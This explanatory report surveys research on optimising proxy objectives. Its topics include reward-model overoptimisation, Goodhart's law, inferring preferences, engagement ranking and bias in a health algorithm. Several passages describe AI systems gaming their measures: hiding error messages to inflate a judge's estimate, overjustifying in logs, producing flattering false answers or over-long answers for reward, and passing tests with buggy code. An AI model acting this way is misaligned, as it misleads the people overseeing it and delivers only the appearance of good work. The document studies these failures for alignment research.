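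They call this deceptive inflation, which means scoring better by making the judge overestimate the results. The opposite problem can arise when a suspicious judge takes a blank log as a sign that the program did nothing. The program may then learn to fill the log with unwanted details. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next week. They prove that if the events alone determine what the judge sees, a program that is best by the judge's standard but not by the true one must show at least one of these faults.

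An engineer who knew the judge's beliefs could correct for them, but this doesn't always work. In the example, a success produces the same message whether or not the program had switched off its error messages. If the judge considers the two equally likely, the feedback reveals only the average of their values. Values of 6 and 6 fit, but so do 2 for a success with errors on and 10 for a success with errors off, and then hiding errors would be the right thing to do. In general, a set of values $\tilde{G}$ fits all the feedback if and only if

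$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ averages to zero under every belief that an observation could give the judge. ($G'$ must also be a sum of rewards for the individual steps.) The constant is harmless, but $G'$ can change which behaviour is best.

In the example with the long logs, no such $G'$ exists, and the correction works. Lang and colleagues tried it in four small simulated settings where standard training had failed, and it found the best behaviour in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the theory predicted ambiguous feedback. In all four settings, they assumed perfect knowledge of the judge's beliefs. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining partial views with some full inspections, which take more effort, or letting judges ask the program about what they can't see. A second camera beside the robot hand would have shown the judges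 what they were missing.

### Caring about things outside the data

Some of what people care about cannot be learned from their feedback on images alone, however good the camera. Wentworth's 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* describes a hypothetical system that learns what someone wants by showing them snapshots of possible worlds to rank. In one of these worlds, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. Unless the system already knows that this matters and points it out, the person will probably not notice it and will rank that world about as high as one without it. But the person cares about the people in that country, whether or not they appear in a picture.

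Wentworth argues that human values depend on variables in people's models of the world. People estimate these variables from what they see, and their feedback reflects those estimates. A later summary, *the pointers problem distilled*, gives the example of another person's experience of happiness, which nobody can observe directly. A system that optimises feedback therefore optimises people's estimates, and it can raise them without improving what is being estimated.

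A user who wants a photograph taken in 1951, but can't tell the date from the picture, will judge by the cars and the clothes. From the pictures the user marks as relevant, a system learns to find ones that look like 1951, including a still from a film shot decades later. The user would reject that still on learning where it came from.

A caption with the date would settle this. The problem is harder when a person wants something that exists only in their model of the world. A patient in 1700 who wanted his humours balanced was asking for something no treatment could provide. A modern doctor would say that he really wanted to be well. This is probably right, but it is an interpretation, and the patient might have disputed it. The problem also affects the proposal to let judges question the system. Lang and colleagues point out that someone would have to translate the system's concepts into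 human ones, and nobody has a general method for this.

### Goals and mistakes

People also make choices that are bad by their own standards, so an observer has to work out both what they want and where they went wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate the two.

A person can be described by a reward function $R$, which contains their goals, and a planner $p$, which turns goals into actions and includes all of their biases. Their behaviour is $\pi = p(R)$. Even if an observer knows $\pi$ perfectly and can predict everything the person will do, any $R$ still fits, because some planner would produce the same behaviour from it.

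Take someone who clicks on a flamingo whenever one appears in the results. Here are three explanations:

- The person wants flamingos and chooses well.
- The person hates flamingos and always chooses the worst option.
- The person wants nothing and clicks on flamingos by reflex.

All of them predict the same clicks in every future search, so no further clicks can decide between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the two that seem absurd. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. The reflex explanation is that description plus a line or two, so it is among the shortest available. The explanation with the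 hatred of flamingos is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so it is hardly any longer, and simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer a goal to its exact opposite.

They also argue that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the shortest ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the person would have to include such facts. They support the claim about length with examples but do not prove it, and the result about opposite goals doesn't depend on it.

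Asking people what they want has the same difficulty, because an answer is also behaviour, and using it as evidence requires assuming that the person is honest and knows their own mind. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. They propose adding "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable way of pursuing it. People must already share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wanted and where that person made a mistake.

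### What modest assumptions recover

The theorem allows for planners that nobody finds plausible, so in practice it matters how little an observer has to assume. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the person is learning to choose well, so that their average loss compared with the best option shrinks towards zero. A viewer may try several genres of film before settling on thrillers. The observer can then guess that the viewer's latest choice is the best one, and over time this guess does almost as well as the viewer. But the observer can't learn whether comedies are a close second or far behind. To recover that, the paper has to assume that the viewer keeps choosing other genres now and then, with frequencies that follow a version of the Bradley-Terry formula for many options, because, as with comparisons, only inconsistent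 choices reveal how strong a preference is.

Other researchers build specific biases into the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers people's preferences along with their false beliefs and their tendency to overweight the near future. It reports that a few actions often fit several explanations, as they also do when people try to explain them. *Human irrationality* (2021) argues that biases can help an observer infer what people want, because people's mistakes carry information about their goals. For example, someone who takes a long detour to avoid a doughnut shop reveals both a weakness for doughnuts and a wish not to eat them. An observer with the wrong model of the bias loses this advantage. Assuming that people are rational when they aren't can lead to worse conclusions than ignoring their behaviour.

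An observer can also learn more by changing the options or their prominence. In one model from *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026), everyone ranks the options in the same order, but some people accept only the best one while others accept any of the top two or three. They take whichever acceptable option stands out most. Everybody takes the best option if a results page makes it the most prominent, so an observer can't tell from the clicks how choosy anyone is. But if the page makes the worst option the most prominent, each person takes the worst one they will accept, which reveals exactly how choosy they are. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) compares how often people choose one option over another before and after a third is added. If its model of choice is correct, the changes in these frequencies reveal how a person ranks all three.

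Both methods require the observer to know what the options were. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of methods for drawing conclusions from incomplete data, calls learning preferences from choices a formidable task when nobody knows which options people considered. A user who never scrolled down to the tenth picture hasn't rejected it. The survey's remedies are stronger assumptions or richer data, such as a record of what the person looked at.

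*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much what feedback reveals can depend on whether the observer intervenes. Suppose that a viewer enjoys 80% of thrillers and 40% of comedies but remembers half of the bad films as good, and so remembers enjoying 90% of the thrillers and 70% of the comedies. This viewer chooses exactly like an unbiased one who really enjoys 90% and 70%, provided that both start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way. Someone who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which viewer made them.

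Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the person already believes. If a film service deliberately recommended several bad films in a row from a viewer's favourite genre, an unbiased viewer would give up on the genre, while a viewer with a strong enough bias would explain the bad films away and keep watching. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a test can distinguish the two viewers as reliably as the observer likes. The test can fail for a fixed distortion like the faulty memory, and it is still unknown whether passive observation could detect confirmation bias. Few people would want a service to show them bad films in order to understand them better, so the test's harm to viewers matters as well as its power.

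*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) is more optimistic about how much a system must learn from feedback, because people want many things only as a means to something else. For example, someone may value a flu vaccination only because they don't want the flu. A system that knows the more basic value and the facts about vaccines can infer that the person values vaccination without any feedback on it. This could greatly reduce the feedback required, but it relies on a normative assumption about the planner, that people's values mostly fit together in this way.

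### What people click and what they say they want

Services that rank by clicks assume people engage with what they want to see. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. According to the company's experiments, people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a feed that showed the newest tweets first.

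In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether users also said they wanted these tweets. They published their hypotheses and methods in advance and recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then answered questions about both sets of tweets, mixed in random order.

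The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

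Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to those sorted by time, so engagement has some value as a proxy. But the improvement was small for such an elaborate system for predicting engagement, and users preferred the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm's tweets to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms want people to come back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

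The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study captured their feeds only at single moments. Their answers are also a proxy, since people may say they want calm political discussion because it sounds better. Treating the answers as the true preference and the clicks as the mistake is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. This assumption is plausible for a tweet that makes someone angry, and less so for a silly video that someone enjoys but wouldn't recommend.

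Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, and it contained less anger and less partisanship than the algorithm's feed. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so it can't show whether people would have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if more had been available.

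## Why can optimising a proxy make results worse?

Optimising a proxy makes results worse when the outputs with the highest proxy scores are worse than those with moderately high scores. This can happen because the proxy occasionally has very large errors, or because a system can raise its score by sacrificing something the proxy doesn't measure. In many cases, though, results keep improving, only less than they would with a perfect proxy.

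These effects are usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described a version of the problem in 1975 in work on British monetary policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law covers both a shortfall, where results are worse than optimising a perfect measure would have given, and a decline, where further optimisation makes results worse. A decline may undo only some of the earlier gains, or it may leave results worse than they were at the start.

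### Picking the top picture

A search engine that returns the most similar of $n$ pictures is doing best-of-$n$ selection, which means taking the candidate with the highest proxy score. Suppose each picture has a true value $V$ to the user and a proxy score $U = V + X$, where $X$ is an error. Let $V$ and $X$ be independent, each with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1).

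A picture with a high score then owes half of it, on average, to its true value and half to luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. For normal distributions with mean zero,

$$E[V \mid U=u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

Let $m_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal numbers. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the highest of $n$ scores averages $\sqrt{2}\,m_n$. Half of that is $m_n/\sqrt{2}$, or about $0.71\,m_n$.

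| Pictures to choose from | True value with a perfect score | True value with this proxy | Proxy score of the chosen picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 3.55 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 4.58 |

The chosen picture gets better as the collection grows, but the shortfall roughly doubles, from 0.45 to 0.95, and the proxy score overstates the picture's value by a factor of two. If the error's standard deviation were 3, the ratio would fall from 0.71 to 0.32, and the best of 1,000 pictures would be worth about 1.0, slightly less than the best of ten in the table. A larger collection would still help, so this kind of error produces a shortfall but not a decline.

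### Rare, enormous errors

Now suppose the score is perfect for most pictures, but one picture in 1,000 has a fault that adds a huge random amount to its score. With ten pictures, faults are rare, and the chosen picture is worth 1.5 on average. With 100, it is worth 2.3. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one fault, in which case the engine returns a faulty picture of average value, and the expected value drops to 1.2. With 10,000, a fault is almost certain, and the expected value is zero, the same as a picture picked at random.

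Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential curve as $x$ grows. They select items whose score passes a threshold $t$ and then raise the threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a heavy tail (in a slightly stricter sense), and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, then

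$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid V+X \ge t] = E[V].$$

In other words, very strict selection does no better than no selection. The score is the sum of the true value and an error. If both follow a standard normal distribution, a score of 6 is about 8,000 times as likely to come from a value of 3 and an error of 3 as from a value of 0 and an error of 6, so the true value behind a high score is probably high too. If the error is heavy-tailed, an extreme score nearly always comes from an extreme error, which is no evidence about the true value. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, stricter selection raises the true value without limit.

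Errors that are independent of the true value can cause a decline from the peak, but they can't make the expected result worse than that of a random pick. This is because a higher true value never lowers an item's chance of being selected, however the errors are distributed.

Errors that depend on the true value can do harm even when they are small and average out. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the score is exact for very good and very bad items, but for middling items, with true values between −1 and 1, it has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. These errors average zero at every true value. But among items that pass a high threshold, overrated middling ones are far more common than excellent ones. Almost all the selected items are therefore middling, and their average true value can't settle above 1, however strict the selection.

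### Systems that produce their own outputs

An image search can return nothing worse than the worst picture in its collection. A system that generates pictures or text doesn't have this limit. Training makes its high-scoring outputs more likely, and each new round scores outputs from the changed system. After many rounds, the system can produce things that the original would almost never have made.

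This is a particular problem for reward models, which are proxies fitted to human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers train another model to score well on the reward model. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, it may learn to reward length itself. Training against it then lengthens answers past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues report seeing models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

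Generation also changes what happens to qualities that the proxy leaves out. Suppose sharpness has no effect on a similarity score and is unrelated to anything that does. A search engine using this score returns pictures of average sharpness. But an image generator trained on it may learn to make blurred pictures if blurring makes the colours easier to match.

### Objectives that leave something out

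*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that leaving part of the true objective out of a proxy can cause unlimited harm under certain conditions. Its example is a service that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four quantities can't sum to more than 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers use the sum of revenue and engagement quality as the proxy.

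Suppose that the service starts at 1 on each of the two measured qualities and at 7 on each of the two omitted ones. Suppose also that nothing can fall below zero and that the system shifts resources evenly from the omitted qualities to the measured ones. (The starting values are invented for illustration.)

| Each measured quality | Each omitted quality | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
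| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The shift helps at first because the service had too little revenue and engagement for the attention it used. After the second row, further shifting does harm. The final step raises the proxy by only 0.14 but lowers the true value by 1.86, leaving the service worse than when it began.

The loss stops there only because the omitted qualities can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns cases in which at least one of them can fall much further. Choose any level of true value, however low. If the floor for an omitted quality is low enough, optimising the proxy eventually takes the true value below that level. The theorem needs these assumptions:

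- People always want more of every quality, and more of any quality uses up some of a shared, limited resource.
- The proxy never changes, and it always rewards more of the qualities it includes.
- Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. No possible gain in revenue can make up for an unlimited loss of well-being.
- The system eventually gets as close as it likes to the highest possible proxy score, or raises the score without limit if there is no highest one.

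The proof starts with all the possible states whose true value is at least the chosen level. The third assumption guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy score in the group. From that state, the system can still lower an omitted quality slightly and use the freed resources to raise a measured one. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the group, so it must be outside the group, with a true value below the chosen level. A system that keeps raising its proxy score therefore has to leave the group.

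The third assumption holds, for example, when each quality brings diminishing returns for the resources it uses and a few technical conditions are met. The first assumption is harder to accept in general, because it requires every quality to compete with every other, whereas better conversations might also make a community happier. When one change improves both, a system that optimises engagement may raise well-being even if nobody asked for that. The theorem also describes the end point of optimisation, but a weak system might never get past the second row of the table.

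### Measuring the rise and fall

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how optimising a language model against a proxy affects its performance on the true objective. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores "gold". They used this gold model to compare pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model.

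To measure how far optimisation had moved the answers, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the optimised one gives it with probability $\pi(y)$,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial policy is zero when the two behave identically. For best-of-n selection it equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.4 for $n = 10$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$.

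As optimisation went on, the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell. Optimising past this peak is called over-optimisation. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and $R$ for the gain in gold score over the original model, these curves fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

A larger $\alpha$ means a faster initial improvement, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier and steeper decline. The curve for best-of-n selection peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at about 37% of the distance at which it returns to zero. Beyond the zero points, both formulas predict results worse than the original model's, with no lower limit. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$,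 which is better evidence than fitting a formula to all the data afterwards.

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. Using four times as many comparisons also improved the results substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

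Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They think noise like that in the picture example explains part of the shortfall. It can't explain the decline, because with independent, normally distributed errors the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of rare, enormous errors, which are another possible explanation. They tested two openly available reward models on random text and chatbot answers, and also searched for text with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They conclude that the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiments probably depended on the true value, because answers that the proxy overrates tend to have features that are bad by the true standard. A stronger search might still have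 found heavy tails.

The gold model was also a stand-in. It was the same type of model as the proxies, and its labels contained no random mistakes. The experiments therefore measured how far a proxy departs from the source of its labels, but not how far that source departs from what people want. Optimising against real human judgements involves both problems.

The same pattern appears in methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, when GPT-4 judged which answers were better. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length can't be the only cause.

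### What a penalty on distance changes

Engineers often penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. They maximise the expected reward minus $\lambda \times \mathrm{KL}$, where a smaller $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this solution to derive an exact formula for the gap in true value between a model trained on the gold reward and one trained on a proxy. The proxy's error on an answer enters the formula as $e^{\text{error}/\lambda}$, so weakening the penalty magnifies the error's effect exponentially.

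In an invented example, a chatbot gives dull answers 89% of the time, helpful ones 10% and flattering but false ones 1%. The true values of these answers are 0, 1 and −1 respectively. The proxy scores the dull and helpful answers correctly but gives the flattering ones a 2.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | True value, trained on gold reward | True value, trained on proxy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.09 | 0.09 |
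| 2 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | −0.67 |

The gap widens at every step, but the model trained on the proxy improves until flattery becomes common. If flattery had a true value of 0.5 instead of −1, the gap would still grow, reaching 0.5 as the penalty approached zero, but the chatbot's true value would rise from about 0.1 to 0.5. The formula therefore predicts a shortfall, but whether results also fall below the starting point depends on how bad the highest-scoring answers are.

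In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' formula, the gap is zero for every $\lambda$ if the errors are independent of the true value, although they describe the gap as growing with the size of the errors. With independent errors, the model still has to move further from its starting point to reach the same true value. With the normal distributions from the picture example, a model trained on the proxy gets 0.71 times the gain of one trained on the gold reward at the same KL divergence, the same ratio as for best-of-n selection.

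The main experiments compare training methods on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering harmful prompts safely, but they don't measure the gap. Best-of-n selection came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, while two common reinforcement learning methods stayed well below it. But the rewards were themselves learned, so a method that raises them efficiently may also reach over-optimisation sooner. The analysis also leaves out biases that all the proxies share, such as a general preference for long answers.

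A penalty on KL divergence from the original model gives little protection when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose that the original model produces a certain worthless answer once in a billion times and that the proxy scores it at a million. Making the model produce it once in 10,000 times raises the average score by 100, with a KL divergence of only about 0.001, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, there is always a model with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The true value of such a model can be about the same as the original's, so the predicted harm is that the optimisation is wasted. They think, however, that ordinary training often wouldn't produce such a model.

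### A small error with a severe result

Small, common errors can do serious damage. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. A program trained in 2018 on a reward learned from human feedback went to the top of the ladder and stayed there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) explains that the learned reward gave credit for being in a promising position, as though that were an achievement in itself.

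They reduce the problem to three states, which we can call waiting, halfway and goal. With illustrative numbers, the true rewards per step are 0, −1 and 100, respectively. Each attempt to leave waiting has a 1% chance of reaching halfway. From there, the program can stay or move on to the goal, which always leads back to waiting. The best behaviour is to keep moving, which earns 99 over an average round of 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step.

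Suppose the proxy gives halfway a reward of 2 instead of −1 and is correct everywhere else. A full round then earns a proxy reward of 102 in 102 steps, or 1 per step, while staying at halfway earns 2 per step. Staying at halfway forever therefore earns the highest average proxy reward. Its true reward is −1 per step, which is the lowest possible average and worse than the zero the program would get by never leaving the waiting state.

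A proxy error of 3 points can matter so much, even next to a reward of 100, because the average error defined at the start of the report depends on how often the program is at halfway. A program that behaves well spends one step in 102 there, so the average error is about 0.03, and an engineer who checked the proxy against good behaviour would have found it almost perfect. Once the program has optimised the proxy, it spends all its time at halfway, and the average error is 3.

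Learning from comparisons can produce this mistake even with unlimited data. When people compare two moves, they may prefer the one that leads to a more promising position, but the standard method assumes that they judge only the reward received so far. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single moves by how promising the resulting positions are, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals each state's promise plus a constant. With longer clips, the method recovers a mixture of reward and promise. In their example, even a slight mixture causes the worst result when the goal is sufficiently valuable and rare.

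The failure occurs only if the system can't reach its goal often and can remain in a promising but unrewarding state. One suggested example is therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder, which might meet both conditions. A therapist may ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, as a first step towards longer periods. An AI therapist rewarded for these one-minute successes could go on producing them forever, because a cured patient would stop coming. This case is hypothetical. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and it proves that a small error can cause a severe decline, not that small errors usually do.

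A broader prediction of decline appears in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider a system that knows how its actions affect the world and optimises a proxy that scores only outcomes and never changes. They prove that such a system does worse than one acting without any information unless the proxy contains a minimum amount of information about what people want. The minimum is

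$$\frac{D}{p},$$

where $p$ is the highest chance, over all outcomes, that a capable system could bring about a particular one, and $D$ grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. Whoever writes the proxy doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so it has to identify enough acceptable ones that at least one of them will be.

How alarming this is depends on the numbers. If the value of optimising an arbitrary goal is 0.01 (including an allowance for its spread), the lowest acceptable value is 0.5 and $p$ is one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or 0.3 gigabytes, which engineers could supply. Marklund and colleagues suggest that far more might be needed, since specifying one acceptable outcome might take terabytes and a proxy might have to cover millions or billions of them. Their theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one group of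 similar outcomes, doesn't help predict the value of others. A reward model is useful only to the extent that this assumption is false, since it has to score new outputs based on the ones it was trained on.

They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any limit on how much information a proxy may contain, however small, some proxy within that limit improves on uninformed behaviour, provided the system doesn't optimise it too hard. The proof establishes that a suitable amount of optimisation exists, but not how to find it without knowing the true objective.

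## Is a gap unavoidable when a system learns from a proxy?

There is almost always some gap when a system learns from a proxy, but engineers can often make it smaller, and it doesn't have to do harm. In a few tasks it can disappear. But a proof shows that if a system can vary its behaviour freely, nearly every proxy ranks at least some pairs of behaviours in the wrong order.

### Losses that lead to the right answer

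Suppose that a system has to sort pictures into relevant and irrelevant ones, and that only the number of errors matters. Like average precision, the error count is hard to train on directly, so engineers minimise a smoother penalty. Let $y$ be 1 for a relevant picture and −1 for an irrelevant one, and let the system give each picture a score $f$, where a positive score means "relevant". The hinge loss is

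$$\max(0,\; 1 - y f).$$

Support vector machines minimise the hinge loss, which is a proxy for the number of errors. The loss is zero when the classifier's score has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and it grows steadily as the score moves the wrong way.

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when minimising such a substitute also minimises the error rate. They call a loss with this property classification-calibrated. The hinge loss has it, as a short calculation shows. Take all the pictures that look the same to the system, and let $\eta$ be the share of them that is relevant. If they get a score $f$ between −1 and 1, their average hinge loss is

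$$\eta(1-f) + (1-\eta)(1+f) = 1 + (1-2\eta)f.$$

The loss is lowest at $f = 1$ if more than half of the pictures are relevant, and at $f = -1$ if fewer than half are. Scores above $1$ or below $-1$ never lower it further. The best score therefore always has the sign that produces the fewest errors.

A system that comes close to the lowest hinge loss also comes close to the lowest error rate. If 80% of the pictures are relevant, the lowest possible hinge loss is 0.4. A negative score labels all of these pictures irrelevant, which raises the error rate by 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8, and the hinge loss by more than 0.6, from 0.4 to above 1. In general, the error rate exceeds its minimum by no more than the hinge loss exceeds its own. In *Large margin classifiers*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe give a relationship of this kind for any nonnegative loss.

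The guarantee assumes that the system can give any score to any kind of picture, and it can fail if the system has to choose from a restricted class of rules. In an invented example, 90% of a collection consists of sunsets with an orange content of 1, and 10% consists of close-ups of oranges with an orange content of 10. The user wants sunsets, and the system can only multiply the orange content by a fixed number $w$. With a positive $w$, it labels every picture relevant and mislabels 10% of them. With a negative $w$, it labels every picture irrelevant and mislabels 90%. The hinge loss is lowest at $w = -0.1$, where it is 0.99, and every positive $w$ gives a loss above 1. A system that optimises the proxy perfectly therefore rejects every sunset, because the close-ups get scores ten times as large and the loss grows with the size of the mistake. A system that could score the two kinds of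 picture separately would make no errors.

A calibrated loss also does not fix a poor choice of data. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a cow detector trained and tested on pictures of cows in grassy fields. It may rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand, even though the loss was right.

### Proof checkers

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe mathematics as an exceptional case in which the gap can disappear. A sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so if someone wants a valid proof of a precisely stated theorem, the proxy of passing the checker coincides with the true objective. Strict selection then does no damage, because no proof that passes is overrated, even one found after a million failed attempts.

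The person still has to state the right theorem. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If somebody enters it into the checker without the words "greater than 2", a system can disprove it, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. The checker will correctly accept the disproof, but the mathematician will have learned nothing about the conjecture. A mathematician may also want a proof that explains why a theorem is true, and the checker doesn't score how well a proof explains. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add that not every reward used in mathematical training is perfectly aligned.

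Most verifiers, procedures that automatically decide whether an output is correct, are weaker than this. A test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that an AI model asked to speed up some code may write a version that passes every test but has a subtle bug on an untested input.

### Predicting cost instead of need

For most tasks, nobody has a procedure for deciding whether an output is what people wanted, but a better proxy may still be available. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied such a case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). American health systems run programmes in which nurses and doctors give extra attention to patients with complex needs. Many of these health systems choose the patients using commercial algorithms that predict how much each person's health care will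 cost in the coming year.

Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used algorithm with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Judged by cost, its own standard, the algorithm treated the two groups alike. Among patients with the median risk score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

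The algorithm did not use race as an input. The difference arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including practical barriers to getting care, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because an accurate prediction reproduces this difference in spending.

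They therefore changed what the algorithm predicts. They trained three new predictors in the same way, each with a different target, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest predictions.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.0% |
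| Chronic conditions that flare up | 12.1% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last. The predictors performed about equally well in most other respects, so a developer who looked only at predictive accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one target over another.

Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. The hospital asked doctors to consider every patient above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 26.9%.

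According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 86% according to Chicago Booth, or 84% according to the news site HealthExec. NIHCM's *Research Insights* says the researchers judged improvements by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than White patients with the same score.

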